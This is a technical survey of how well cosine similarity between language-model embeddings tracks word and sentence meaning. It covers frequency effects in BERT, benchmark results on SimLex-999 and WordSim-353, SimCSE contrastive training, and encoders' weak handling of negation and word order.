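Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, blame vector length. In BERT's last layer, the length of a word's mean vector correlated with log frequency at 0.38, or 0.17 for stopwords. Cosine divides by length, so they suggest that the longer vectors of common words push the score down. Their remedy multiplies each length by a discount α that depends on the word's frequency f:

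cos_α(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ α(x) ‖y‖ α(y)), where α = 1 + m(b − log f)

They chose m and b to maximise accuracy on the WiC training pairs, with separate values for stopwords.

The explanation is incomplete because a vector's length alone doesn't affect the cosine. Longer vectors could lower the cosine only if their dot products grew by a smaller factor than the product of their lengths, which would mean the angles between them had changed.

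The correction can still work because it amounts to dividing the ordinary cosine by a number that depends on frequency. For two uses of one word, this has the same effect as changing the threshold. With their values for ordinary words, and assuming natural logarithms, the correction lowers their threshold of 0.545 to about 0.535 for a word with 1,000 occurrences and 0.504 for one with a million.

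On new WiC pairs, recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that the method finds) rose from 0.75 to 0.84. Precision (the share of its "same" answers that are right) fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.68 to 0.71. The gain is modest, given that answering "same" every time would score about 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of both labels. On such a set, these recall and precision figures imply that accuracy fell from about 0.66 to 0.65.

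Lowering the threshold for all words would also raise recall and reduce precision somewhat. Better evidence for the correction is that, after it was applied, cosine fell about half as steeply with increasing frequency, and the shortfall in "same" answers shrank for the most frequent tenth of pairs. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tested only the 12-layer BERT on the WiC dataset.

### Where frequent and rare words lie

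Other studies of word frequency and vector length have produced conflicting results. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found that frequent words lie closer to the origin, and closer together, than rare words do.

| Frequency rank | Mean length | Mean distance to the three nearest words | Distance divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
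| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

These are BERT's input vectors, one per word, before any context has affected them. Li and colleagues used them as a stand-in for contextual embeddings and argued that word frequency could distort similarity scores for sentences. But the last column shows that much of the extra distance between rare words comes from their vectors being longer, and cosine ignores length. The table gives no reason to expect low cosines between common words in particular.

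Contextual embeddings don't show one consistent relationship between word frequency and vector length either. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that rare words lie near the origin and frequent words far from it in multilingual BERT, and cites the opposite result for English BERT. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira likewise cite one study in which BERT's vectors get longer with frequency and another in which they get shorter. The studies differ in which vectors they measure, and nobody seems to have reconciled their results.

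### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the WiC and SCWS frequency tests on a recent next-token language model or a contrastively trained embedding model. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still listed underestimating the similarity of common words among cosine's faults, but their own experiments again used BERT.

The closest evidence comes from GPT-2. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found that frequent words had more widely spread vectors in its largest version (about 1.6 billion parameters) but not in a version with 345 million. Model size may therefore matter, and larger models could show the effect too. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii did not compare the cosines with human judgements.

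Other recent studies find different frequency effects. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the context-free vectors of common words settle earlier in training, while those of rare words keep traces of their random starting values. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that whole-text embeddings from Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models align with frequent tokens that carry little meaning. An alignment shared by all texts would make unrelated texts look too similar, which is a different error from understating the similarity of common words.

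Repeating the study on newer models would require good frequency counts, but many developers don't disclose their training data. Wu and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from an open collection of text. The Pythia models avoid this problem because their training data is public, but researchers would have to enter each sentence twice, as with other left-to-right models.

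## How well does cosine predict human ratings of word pairs?

The people who rated the word pairs in SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN saw them without context, so anyone who tests a contextual model on these benchmarks must first reduce each word to one vector.

A single vector for a word can come from the bare word, a short prompt, an average over many sentences, or the first principal component of the word's vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most. It can also come from giving the model the word's definition without the word itself. The choice of method can change the score as much as switching models does. On SimLex-999, the second layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 has scored a Spearman correlation of 0.135 with one method and 0.497 with another.

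### Averaging over sentences

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and three related models on four sets of word pairs (2,005 different words in all), including SimLex-999 and WordSim-353. They got a vector for each word either by running the model on the word alone or by averaging the word's vectors from sampled sentences. Averaging predicted the human ratings clearly better, perhaps because words rarely appeared alone in the models' training data.

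More sentences raised the SimLex-999 scores, with diminishing returns. The best layer is in brackets.

| Sentences in total | Average per word | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.457 (1) | |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.501 (3) | 0.504 (1) |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.512 (3) | 0.512 (6) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.513 (3) | 0.524 (15) |

For comparison, word2vec scored 0.442 and GloVe 0.371. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates BERT's score, but only slightly. With 500,000 sentences, the smaller BERT still scored 0.502 with the layer fixed at 1.

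Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures for "once", where the squared length M of the mean vector and the variance V around it are nearly equal, show why the returns diminish. Averaging over k unrelated sentences reduces the variance to V/k, so the cosine between this average and the word's true mean vector is about

√(M / (M + V/k))

This value rises from 0.70 with one sentence to 0.91 with five, 0.95 with ten and 0.995 with a hundred. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, likewise gained very little by using 100 sentences per word instead of 10.

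The formula also suggests why the best layer tends to move up as the number of sentences grows. Upper-layer vectors vary more between contexts, so it takes more sentences to estimate a word's mean vector accurately. But the larger BERT's score rose by only 0.02 as its best layer moved from 1 to 15, so several layers must score nearly the same.

### Why the scores from 2019 are so low

Ethayarajh reported much lower scores a year earlier, using each word's first principal component as its vector. On SimLex-999, BERT scored 0.320 in layer 2 and 0.233 in the last layer, while GPT-2's last layer scored 0.140. On MEN, GPT-2's scores ranged from −0.009 to 0.036, so its cosines had essentially no relation to the ratings. Even so, BERT's first principal components often did better than GloVe and FastText, a static model that also uses parts of words.

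The scores for GloVe and FastText in that comparison are also unusually low. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, tested the same kinds of static vectors and averaged the contextual ones over sentences from all of English Wikipedia.

| SimLex-999 | Ethayarajh | Bommasani and colleagues, 100,000 sentences | Gupta and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
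| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.371 | 0.376 |
| FastText | 0.239 | | 0.416 |
| BERT, 12 layers, best layer reported | 0.320 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers, layer 2 | 0.135 | 0.455 | 0.497 |

GloVe and FastText have no layers to choose from and no contexts to combine, so how the vectors were reduced can't explain their low scores. The likely cause is missing words, since many benchmark words would not have appeared in the five STS contexts that Ethayarajh required, and a fair comparison would have limited the static models to the same vocabulary. Evaluation software commonly gives a missing word the average of all available vectors. Two missing words then have a cosine of 1 whether they are synonyms or unrelated, which lowers the correlation. The paper does not discuss the low baselines, so this is a guess.

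Comparing the first and last columns gives a rough idea of how much using the principal component lowered the scores. In the 2019 results, GloVe and FastText each score about 0.18 lower, BERT scores 0.20 lower, and GPT-2 scores 0.36 lower. If missing words lowered every model's score by about 0.18, then the principal component lowered BERT's score only slightly, and missing words explain only about half of GPT-2's drop.

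A principal component can be a poor substitute for an average. Suppose a word has the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their average is (10, 0), but their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, is (0, 1), at right angles to the average. The problem is worst when the same direction dominates the variation of every word, as it seems to in GPT-2, where one direction accounted for around 30% of the variance. The first components of most GPT-2 words may therefore have been nearly the same vector, in which case their cosines could not have distinguished synonyms from unrelated words. This makes the results a poor guide to how well GPT-2's embeddings capture word meaning.

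### Lower and upper layers

All of these studies found the best scores in the lower part of the model, at least when they averaged over a modest number of sentences. Vulić and colleagues measured every layer of BERT on Multi-SimLex, a newer set of 1,888 pairs rated for similarity in the same way as SimLex-999. With 100 sentences per word, the English scores were:

| Layer | Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
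|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.361 | 0.390 |

The input vectors, which contain no context yet, score only 0.01 below the best layer. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues got their best SimLex-999 score for the 12-layer RoBERTa (0.510) from the input layer. The layers that add context improve scores little on a benchmark where people rated the words without context.

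A good static model can compete with BERT. Gupta and Jaggi trained Sent2Vec, which learns static vectors by predicting a word from the rest of its sentence, on the same Wikipedia text they used for averaging BERT's embeddings. Sent2Vec scored 0.503 on SimLex-999, close to BERT's 0.522, and 0.741 on WordSim-353, ahead of BERT's 0.701. They tuned Sent2Vec's settings on the benchmarks, but they also chose BERT's best layer for each one.

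Vulić and colleagues conclude that knowledge of word meaning is concentrated in the lower layers but spread over several of them. Averaging a word's vectors over a range of lower layers worked better than using any single layer, although the English score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518. Including BERT's special start and end tokens in the average lowered the score. A BERT trained on 104 languages did much worse than one trained on a single language.

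Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the embeddings brings the scores of late layers roughly level with those of middle layers. Some of the drop in the upper layers therefore comes from a few coordinates that dominate the cosine, which makes the low scores weaker evidence that those layers lack knowledge of word meaning.

### Bare words and prompts

Most people who use embeddings today call a model built to produce them, usually one trained to compare sentences or passages. Many give it a single word with no surrounding text. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, did this with 13 models and about 80,000 words from WordNet. They compared the cosines of related and random pairs, without using human ratings. Word2vec, GloVe, Sentence-BERT (a BERT trained to compare sentences) and Google's PaLM embedding model were best at separating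 related pairs from random ones. The language model OpenELM and OpenAI's embedding model ADA-002 gave high cosines to both kinds of pair.

ADA-002 did well on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?", even though it gives random words high cosines. The model's answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with France − Paris + Rome. ADA-002 got 41% right and GloVe 35%, but LLaMA2 got 14%, and LLaMA3, Mistral and OpenELM got 5% or less. ADA-002 is an embedding model, while the four with low scores are ordinary next-token models. Testing words without context may put next-token models at a particular disadvantage, since they can give the first tokens of different inputs nearly identical vectors.

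Ranjan measured how much the input format matters by giving each word to seven embedding models in eight formats. Four of them only added spaces or nothing at all, and the other four added a few words. These are some of the SimLex-999 scores:

| Model | Bare word | Space on both sides | "meaning: dog" | "Represent the semantic concept: dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.391 | 0.457 | 0.587 |
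| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.550 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.641 | 0.619 |
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.692 |

Given bare words, voyage-3 scores −0.071 on SimLex-999, as if its embeddings carried no information about word meaning. Adding two spaces, which provide no information about the word, raises the score to 0.391, and the longest prompt raises it to 0.587. With that prompt, the model also scores 0.715 on WordSim-353 and 0.826 on MEN. The low initial score therefore came from the way the model embeds bare words. Ranjan suggests that it learned mainly from sentences and can't handle isolated tokens.

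The format mattered about as much as the choice of model. With each model in its best format, the SimLex-999 scores range from 0.567 to 0.692, a spread of 0.125. The median gap between a model's best and worst formats is 0.168. Comparing two models in only one format could easily put them in the wrong order. For example, all-mpnet-base-v2 scores 0.034 higher than text-embedding-3-small with bare words, but 0.102 lower with "meaning:".

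No prompt suits every model or benchmark. The prompt "Represent the semantic concept:" gave embed-english-v3.0 its best score on SimLex-999 but its worst on WordSim-353, 0.649 compared with 0.715 for the bare word. The same prompt lowered all-mpnet-base-v2's scores on all three benchmarks. Adding a single space before the word lowered text-embedding-3-large's score on WordSim-353 from 0.723 to 0.551. Spaces have no effect on some of the models, which Ranjan attributes to their tokenizers.

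Ranjan also picked the best format for each model using the same word pairs as the final scores, so the top figures are probably a little too high. Sampling error could also explain small differences, since a correlation near 0.69 on 999 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way.

### Definitions instead of words

Ordinary next-token models can also score well if the input suits their training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B a series of dictionary definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defined. After the last arrow, the model had to supply the word itself. The researchers took the vector at that arrow from the second-to-last layer.

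This suits a next-token model because its upper layers mainly carry information about the next token, which at the arrow is the word of interest.

With 48 example definitions, the cosines between LLaMA3's vectors correlated with the SimLex-999 ratings at 0.705. In the same study, FastText scored 0.464 and BERT 0.581. Replacing the cosine with the rank correlation of the two vectors' coordinates raised LLaMA3's score to 0.771 but hardly changed FastText's or BERT's.

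The 0.705 is not directly comparable with the scores for bare words, because the model was given a definition that specifies each word's sense. The raters saw only the word and presumably thought of its most familiar sense. The definitions seem to have come from WordNet, which gives the same definition to all the words that share a sense. If so, some synonyms may have had a cosine close to 1 just because their definitions were identical, regardless of what the model had learned about the words. Xu and colleagues do not report a score with such pairs removed.

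LLaMA3 also does better on similarity than on relatedness, the reverse of the usual pattern. On MTurk-771, whose pairs are rated mainly for relatedness, its cosines scored 0.668, below FastText's 0.753. Using definitions as input probably favours similarity, because a definition describes what kind of thing a word refers to, and related words such as "coffee" and "cup" may have definitions with little in common.

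### Comparing cosine with the model's own choices

Comparing cosines with human ratings tests both whether the model's knowledge matches people's and whether the cosine reflects that knowledge. One way to separate the two is to ask the model about words and compare its answers with its own vectors. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations*, using eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns.

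In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue appeared in 313 trials, which together covered every other noun. In the free-association task, the researchers prompted the model 126 times with each cue, and it listed five associated words each time. The researchers treated two cues as similar if they produced similar patterns of answers, and compared these similarities with the cosines between the models' hidden states after subtracting the mean vector.

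Averaged over all models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors, the Pearson correlation between the hidden-state cosines for pairs of nouns and the model's own answers was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The hidden-state cosines correlated at 0.20 with cosines from FastText and at 0.74 with the average cosines of the other seven models. So a model's cosines matched those of the other models far more closely than they matched its own answers.

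This does not necessarily mean that cosine misrepresents what a model has learned. Free association produces a wide range of answers, and two related cues may share few of them, so the similarities computed from them are noisy. The study also drew its pairs at random from 5,000 nouns. Most such pairs are unrelated, and there is little basis for deciding whether "violin" is closer to "gravel" or to "tax". SimLex-999 contains many more pairs that clearly differ in similarity, so the correlation of 0.43 in this study is not straightforwardly worse than the 0.69 on SimLex-999.

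The extraction method also affected the results. Averaging over 50 natural sentences gave a forced-choice correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.46 when the noun was placed in the task's own instructions and 0.43 when it was placed in "What is the meaning of the word…?" The best layer was about 30% of the way up with these two prompts but about 72% of the way up with averaging, so a recommendation to use the lower layers may not apply to averaged vectors.

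### What does a weak score show?

A weak score has at least four possible causes. The model may not encode the words' meanings well, the method of extracting embeddings may lose that information, cosine may not reflect it, or the benchmark's ratings may measure something other than similarity of meaning.

The clearest cases of poor extraction are voyage-3 on bare words and GPT-2's principal components, since voyage-3 does far better with other inputs and GPT-2 with another reduction. LLaMA3's score rose from 0.705 to 0.771 when only the comparison between vectors changed, so its lower score was due to the cosine.

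The choice of benchmark matters when a model's cosines follow relatedness more than similarity. Ranjan lists scores for four static models that range from 0.37 to 0.48 on SimLex-999 and from 0.74 to 0.81 on MEN, which measures relatedness. A low SimLex-999 score with a high MEN score therefore suggests that the vectors capture one kind of meaning, relatedness, but not the similarity that SimLex-999 measures.

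Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to establish, because a better prompt might always show that the model had the knowledge. The best evidence comes from another test by Xu and colleagues, in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Using rank correlation, LLaMA3 predicted 52.4% of their choices. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no predictor could exceed about 67.7% because people disagree with each other. The model failed most often where people seemed to have relied on colour, followed by texture and shape. A model trained only on text may never have learned that two objects share a particular shade of yellow.

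A correlation of 0.7 with human ratings shows that the vectors contain a good deal of information about similarity and that cosine reflects it. A correlation near zero is weak evidence about the model until someone has tried other inputs, layers and ways of comparing the vectors. Running the same test on a static model with a known score, such as GloVe, also helps, because an unusually low result for that model suggests a problem with the test.

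### How much room is left?

Ranjan's best SimLex-999 score, 0.692, lies between the agreement of two individual raters (0.67) and that of one rater with the rest (0.78). On WordSim-353, the best score, 0.811 from text-embedding-3-large, is higher than both measures of human agreement. These scores alone don't show that WordSim-353 is solved or that SimLex-999 nearly is.

But neither kind of agreement is a ceiling, because the models have to predict an average rating. If k raters agree with one another at r on average, the reliability of their average is

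kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

WordSim-353 has 13 raters, and the average correlation between two raters is r = 0.61, so the reliability of their mean rating is about 0.95. A perfect predictor would therefore correlate with the mean rating at about 0.98, the square root of that reliability. SimLex-999 would have the same limit with only ten raters per pair.

A correlation can be converted into how often cosine correctly picks which of two random word pairs people rated higher. Guessing is right half the time. If ratings and cosines both follow a bell curve, cosine is right about 55% of the time at a correlation of 0.14, the score of GPT-2's last layer in 2019. At 0.69, the score of the best embedding models on SimLex-999, it is right about 75% of the time. That is close to a typical SimLex-999 rater, who at 0.78 would be right about 79% of the time. A predictor at the limit of 0.98 would be right about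 94% of the time.

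## Does cosine work for whole sentences?

The first methods for getting a single sentence vector from BERT worked badly. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested them on seven sets of rated sentence pairs, most from the STS competitions. Averaging BERT's token vectors gave a mean Spearman correlation of 0.548, and using the start token's vector gave only 0.292. Averaging static GloVe vectors gave 0.613.

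BERT's training tasks explain much of this. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Neither task requires the pooled vectors of two sentences with similar meanings to point in similar directions.

BERT's vectors did contain some of the missing information. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) averaged BERT's first and last layers and got a correlation of 0.567. Whitening those vectors, which evens out their spread over directions, raised the correlation to 0.663 without any change to BERT. The uneven spread had therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.1.

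GPT-style models can have the same problem. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, took 500 excerpts from two books and replaced one word in each, once with a synonym and once with a random word. In one excerpt, "good relations" became "right relations" with the synonym and "than relations" with the random word. When token vectors were averaged, the cosines between original and altered excerpts differed by only about 0.00006 on average between the two kinds of replacement. The two sets of cosines correlated at 0.94 across excerpts, so the score depended much more on the excerpt than on whether the new word made sense. The test is harsh, because changing one word in about 46 can't change the average much and "right" is a poor synonym for "good". It still suggests that small changes of meaning barely affect the cosine.

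### Contrastive training

Contrastive training addresses the problem directly. SimCSE's version works as follows:

1. Take a batch of sentence pairs in which the two members of each pair should count as similar.
2. Run every sentence through the model to get one vector for each.
3. Compute the cosine between each first sentence and the second sentence of every pair in the batch.
4. Compute a loss that is low when a sentence's own partner has the highest cosine by a clear margin.
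5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with a new batch.

For the i-th pair, with vectors hᵢ and hᵢ⁺, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs in the batch. The temperature τ is a small constant that controls how much a given gap between cosines matters.

Suppose τ is 0.05, the batch has 64 pairs, and a sentence has a cosine of 0.80 with its partner and 0.50 with each of the other 63 sentences. The fraction inside the logarithm is then about 0.86, and the loss is 0.145. If training lowers the other 63 cosines to 0.10, the loss falls to about 0.00005. The model can reduce its loss only by changing cosines, so cosine is the natural score to use after training. This doesn't settle whether training also removes the freedom to rescale the vectors.

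The unsupervised version of SimCSE pairs each of a million Wikipedia sentences with itself. The two vectors differ because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Gao and colleagues applied the same dropout pattern to both copies, making their vectors identical, the correlation on a development set fell from 0.825 to 0.436.

The supervised version uses natural language inference (NLI) data, in which people read a sentence and wrote one statement that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. The true statement serves as the partner, and the false one adds a term to the denominator. The false statement is called a "hard negative" because it resembles the original sentence, but the model must learn to give it a dissimilar embedding.

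These are the average correlations on the seven datasets, all for the 12-layer BERT except GloVe:

| Sentence vector | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| BERT, special token | 0.292 |
| BERT, average of last layer | 0.548 |
| BERT, average of first and last layers | 0.567 |
| GloVe, average | 0.613 |
| BERT, first and last layers, whitened | 0.663 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.749 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 0.763 |
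| SimCSE, supervised | 0.816 |

The unsupervised result is striking because the model saw no judgements of similarity at all. With the larger RoBERTa, supervised SimCSE reached 0.838.

Training can make cosine a better measure of sentence similarity even when the loss doesn't include it. Reimers and Gurevych trained the Sentence-BERT model in the table to classify sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The classifier received the two sentence vectors, u and v, and their absolute difference at each coordinate, |u − v|. After this training, the cosines tracked similarity of meaning much better, and Euclidean distance gave about the same results. SimCSE's higher score with the same kind of data suggests that training on the cosine itself helps further, although the two methods differ in other ways.

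A model that reads both sentences together can do slightly better than one that compares separate vectors. After training on NLI data and rated pairs, the 24-layer BERT scored 0.888 on the STS Benchmark when it read both sentences together, compared with 0.861 for the cosine between Sentence-BERT vectors. But finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way would require about 50 million runs of the model, which Reimers and Gurevych estimated would take 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, the same search took about five seconds.

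### A good ranking without a common scale

The loss depends only on the gaps between cosines, so adding 0.1 to a sentence's cosines with its partner and with all the others would leave its loss unchanged. The size of the gaps depends on the temperature, since a gap of 0.06 at τ = 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.30 at τ = 0.05. Two models can therefore learn to rank sentences equally well even if their cosines fall in different ranges.

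Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, grouped sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark by human similarity rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, and computed their cosines with ten newer encoders. The cosines tended to rise with the ratings, as the ranking claim requires. But for the least similar pairs, rated between 0 and 0.2, most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1.

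*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports a similar difference on Reddit comments. The average cosine between random comments was 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.520 with BGE-base, although both encoders were trained for sentence similarity. A cosine of 0.4 would be well above average for all-mpnet-base-v2 but below average for BGE-base, so each model needs its own baseline even after contrastive training.

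### Two vectors for the same sentence

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, argue that cosine similarity is weak evidence of what sentence vectors encode. They took 1,000 sentences in each of six European languages and computed three vectors for each sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special token, and the vector of one random token. They used multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa and two later models from the same family, DeBERTa and Electra.

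A sentence's averaged vector and its special-token vector were close together in RoBERTa but nearly at right angles in DeBERTa and Electra. Nastase and Merlo then trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector, using a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. The table gives the average scores for tasks on word forms (morphology) and sentence structure (syntax).

| Model | Cosine of the two vectors | Morphology, average | Morphology, special token | Syntax, average | Syntax, special token |
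|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fairly low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | high | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Electra | near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.774 |

Electra is the clearest example of a model whose two vectors are nearly orthogonal but perform almost equally well. DeBERTa is a weaker example because its special-token vector scores 0.13 and 0.17 lower than its other vector.

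RoBERTa shows the reverse pattern, with close vectors and very different scores, but its low scores may be partly due to the classifier. Many of them are almost exactly 0.333. If the benchmark averages F1 over the two possible answers, as seems likely, a classifier that always gives the same answer on a balanced task scores 0.333. On the task of recognising whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, RoBERTa's special-token vector scored 0.771, close to the average's 0.813. So that vector contains grammatical information, and the classifiers may have failed to extract it on the other tasks.

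In another experiment, Nastase and Merlo trained a network to recognise a sentence's sequence of phrases from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. This worked for BERT and Electra, so Electra's nearly orthogonal vectors seem to encode phrase structure in much the same way.

A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose every averaged vector is the sum of a constant vector a and a part s that depends on the sentence, and every special-token vector is the sum of a different constant b and the same s. If a and b have length 10, s has length 1, and all three are at right angles, the cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01, even though both vectors contain identical information about the sentence. If instead both kinds of vector shared one constant of length 10 but had unrelated sentence parts of length 1, again with everything at right angles, their cosine would be 100/101, or about 0.99.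 A classifier can be trained to ignore a constant, but the constant always affects the cosine. Large coordinates shared by most tokens, like those that Timkey and van Schijndel found in the English RoBERTa, would act as such a constant.

The study is good evidence against the diagnostic claim when the vectors come from different pooling methods. The cosine between two such vectors doesn't show whether they encode different things or are interchangeable. But the study only compares vectors of the same sentence, so it doesn't test the ranking claim that, with one pooling method throughout, sentences with similar meanings have higher cosines than sentences with different meanings. It also excludes encoders trained to compare sentences, where the ranking claim has the most support.

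### Negation

Adding "not" can reverse what a sentence asserts while changing almost none of its words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR. A long sentence from US federal regulations states that funding "may be available" for certain grants. The negated version, with "may not be available", has a higher cosine with the original (0.98) than a near-paraphrase with "may very well be available" (0.96).

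The example is weaker evidence against cosine than it looks. The near-paraphrase adds two words, while the negation adds only one. Funding that may be available also may not be, so the two sentences don't contradict each other. One example can't show how often this happens.

Cao tested the effect on the training part of the STS Benchmark. For each pair, a program added a negation to the first sentence or removed one. Cao then checked whether the first sentence had a higher cosine similarity to its negated version or to its original partner. Averaged over the encoders, the negated version scored higher in 99% of cases when people had rated the original pair's similarity between 0 and 0.2, in 52% when the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% when it was above 0.8, where the two sentences are nearly equivalent.

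In one such case, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine encoders gave the negated sentence a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

The right score for a negated sentence is harder to determine. Cao points out that the STS scale is mostly about topic. On the 0-to-1 version, 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. The scale has no level for contradiction. Nobody rated Cao's negated sentences, but STS raters gave the sentences about birds flying into and out of a nest 2 out of 5, or 0.4. If raters would treat negation the same way, the encoders score it too high, since they give negated sentences about the same similarity as pairs rated between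 0.6 and 0.8.

Word overlap complicates the comparison further. A negated sentence repeats nearly every word of the original, while a paraphrase usually replaces many of them. A high cosine between a sentence and its negation could mean that the encoder fails to capture negation, or only that it weights shared words heavily.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated word overlap from meaning. The test had 20 original sentences, each with four variants. Two variants kept the meaning and two reversed it, and one of each pair shared many words with the original while the other shared few. Frias ran nine encoder configurations and first compared high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements, as a test that ignored word overlap might. About 72% of the distinct words in a reversal and its original appeared in both, against 6% for a restatement. The reversal was closer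 to the original than the restatement was in all 180 comparisons.

When Frias compared variants with similar overlap, the result was mostly the opposite. In 29 of 36 comparisons, reversing the meaning moved the vector further than restating it did. With overlap held fixed, the chance that a same-meaning pair had a higher cosine than an opposite-meaning pair ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to about 0.82, depending on the encoder. These figures are rough because the test has only 80 pairs, all from one author's project. They suggest that many trained encoders respond to a reversal of meaning, but that a large difference in wording easily outweighs this effect.

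Studies of models that match text with pictures or sounds have found similar results. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measures how adding "not" before a concept changes its text vector. The change is about 31% of the vector's length, and its direction is fairly consistent across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between changes. The model therefore encodes negation, but two vectors of equal length that differ by 31% of that length still have a cosine of about 0.95. In one of the audio models in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), adding or removing a negation had only 12% of the effect of changing the concept.

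### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. If we average static embeddings, the two sentences get identical vectors, so their cosine is exactly 1, whereas a contextual model can give them different vectors.

Averaged sentence vectors retain information about a verb's arguments, the noun phrases it links together. On a task in Nastase and Merlo's benchmark that involves sentences with swapped arguments, a classifier scored 0.974 with BERT's averaged vectors and 0.978 with Electra's. But these scores don't show that cosine similarity reflects this information.

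Evidence on the cosine itself is more indirect. *The Sound of Absence* compares texts that mention the same two sounds but negate different ones, such as "rain but no thunder" and "thunder but no rain". Their text vectors had a similarity of 0.70 in one model and 0.90 in the other. In the first model, replacing a sound lowered the similarity further, to 0.58. The vectors thus depend more on which sounds a text mentions than on which of them is absent.

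*When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) suggests why weak sensitivity to word order could go unnoticed. When the researchers scrambled sentences, language models' answers changed least where the order added little information, as in "the dog ate the biscuit", where we know who did the eating from the words alone. The models almost always gave the same answer after scrambling on a sentiment task, but agreement could fall to nearly random on an entailment task. An encoder that ignored roles would therefore lose few points on a benchmark made up mostly of sentences with only one plausible reading. It would lose more on sentences with reversible roles. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, on which models failed until they had trained on such pairs.

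### Why topic can outweigh truth

A contrastively trained model learns whatever distinguishes a sentence's training partner from the other sentences in the batch. Those other sentences are usually random, so most are on other topics, and recognising the topic is enough to find the partner.

If a batch pairs "The horse is white" with "The horse has a white coat" at a cosine of 0.80, and the 63 other sentences are unrelated and have a cosine of 0.10 with the first, the loss at τ = 0.05 is already close to zero. The cosine with "The horse is not white" could be 0.95, but that sentence isn't in the batch, so the loss does nothing to lower it. Adding it as a hard negative raises the loss to about 3.05, and training then pushes the two sentences strongly apart. How well a trained encoder handles negation therefore depends on whether its training data included such cases.

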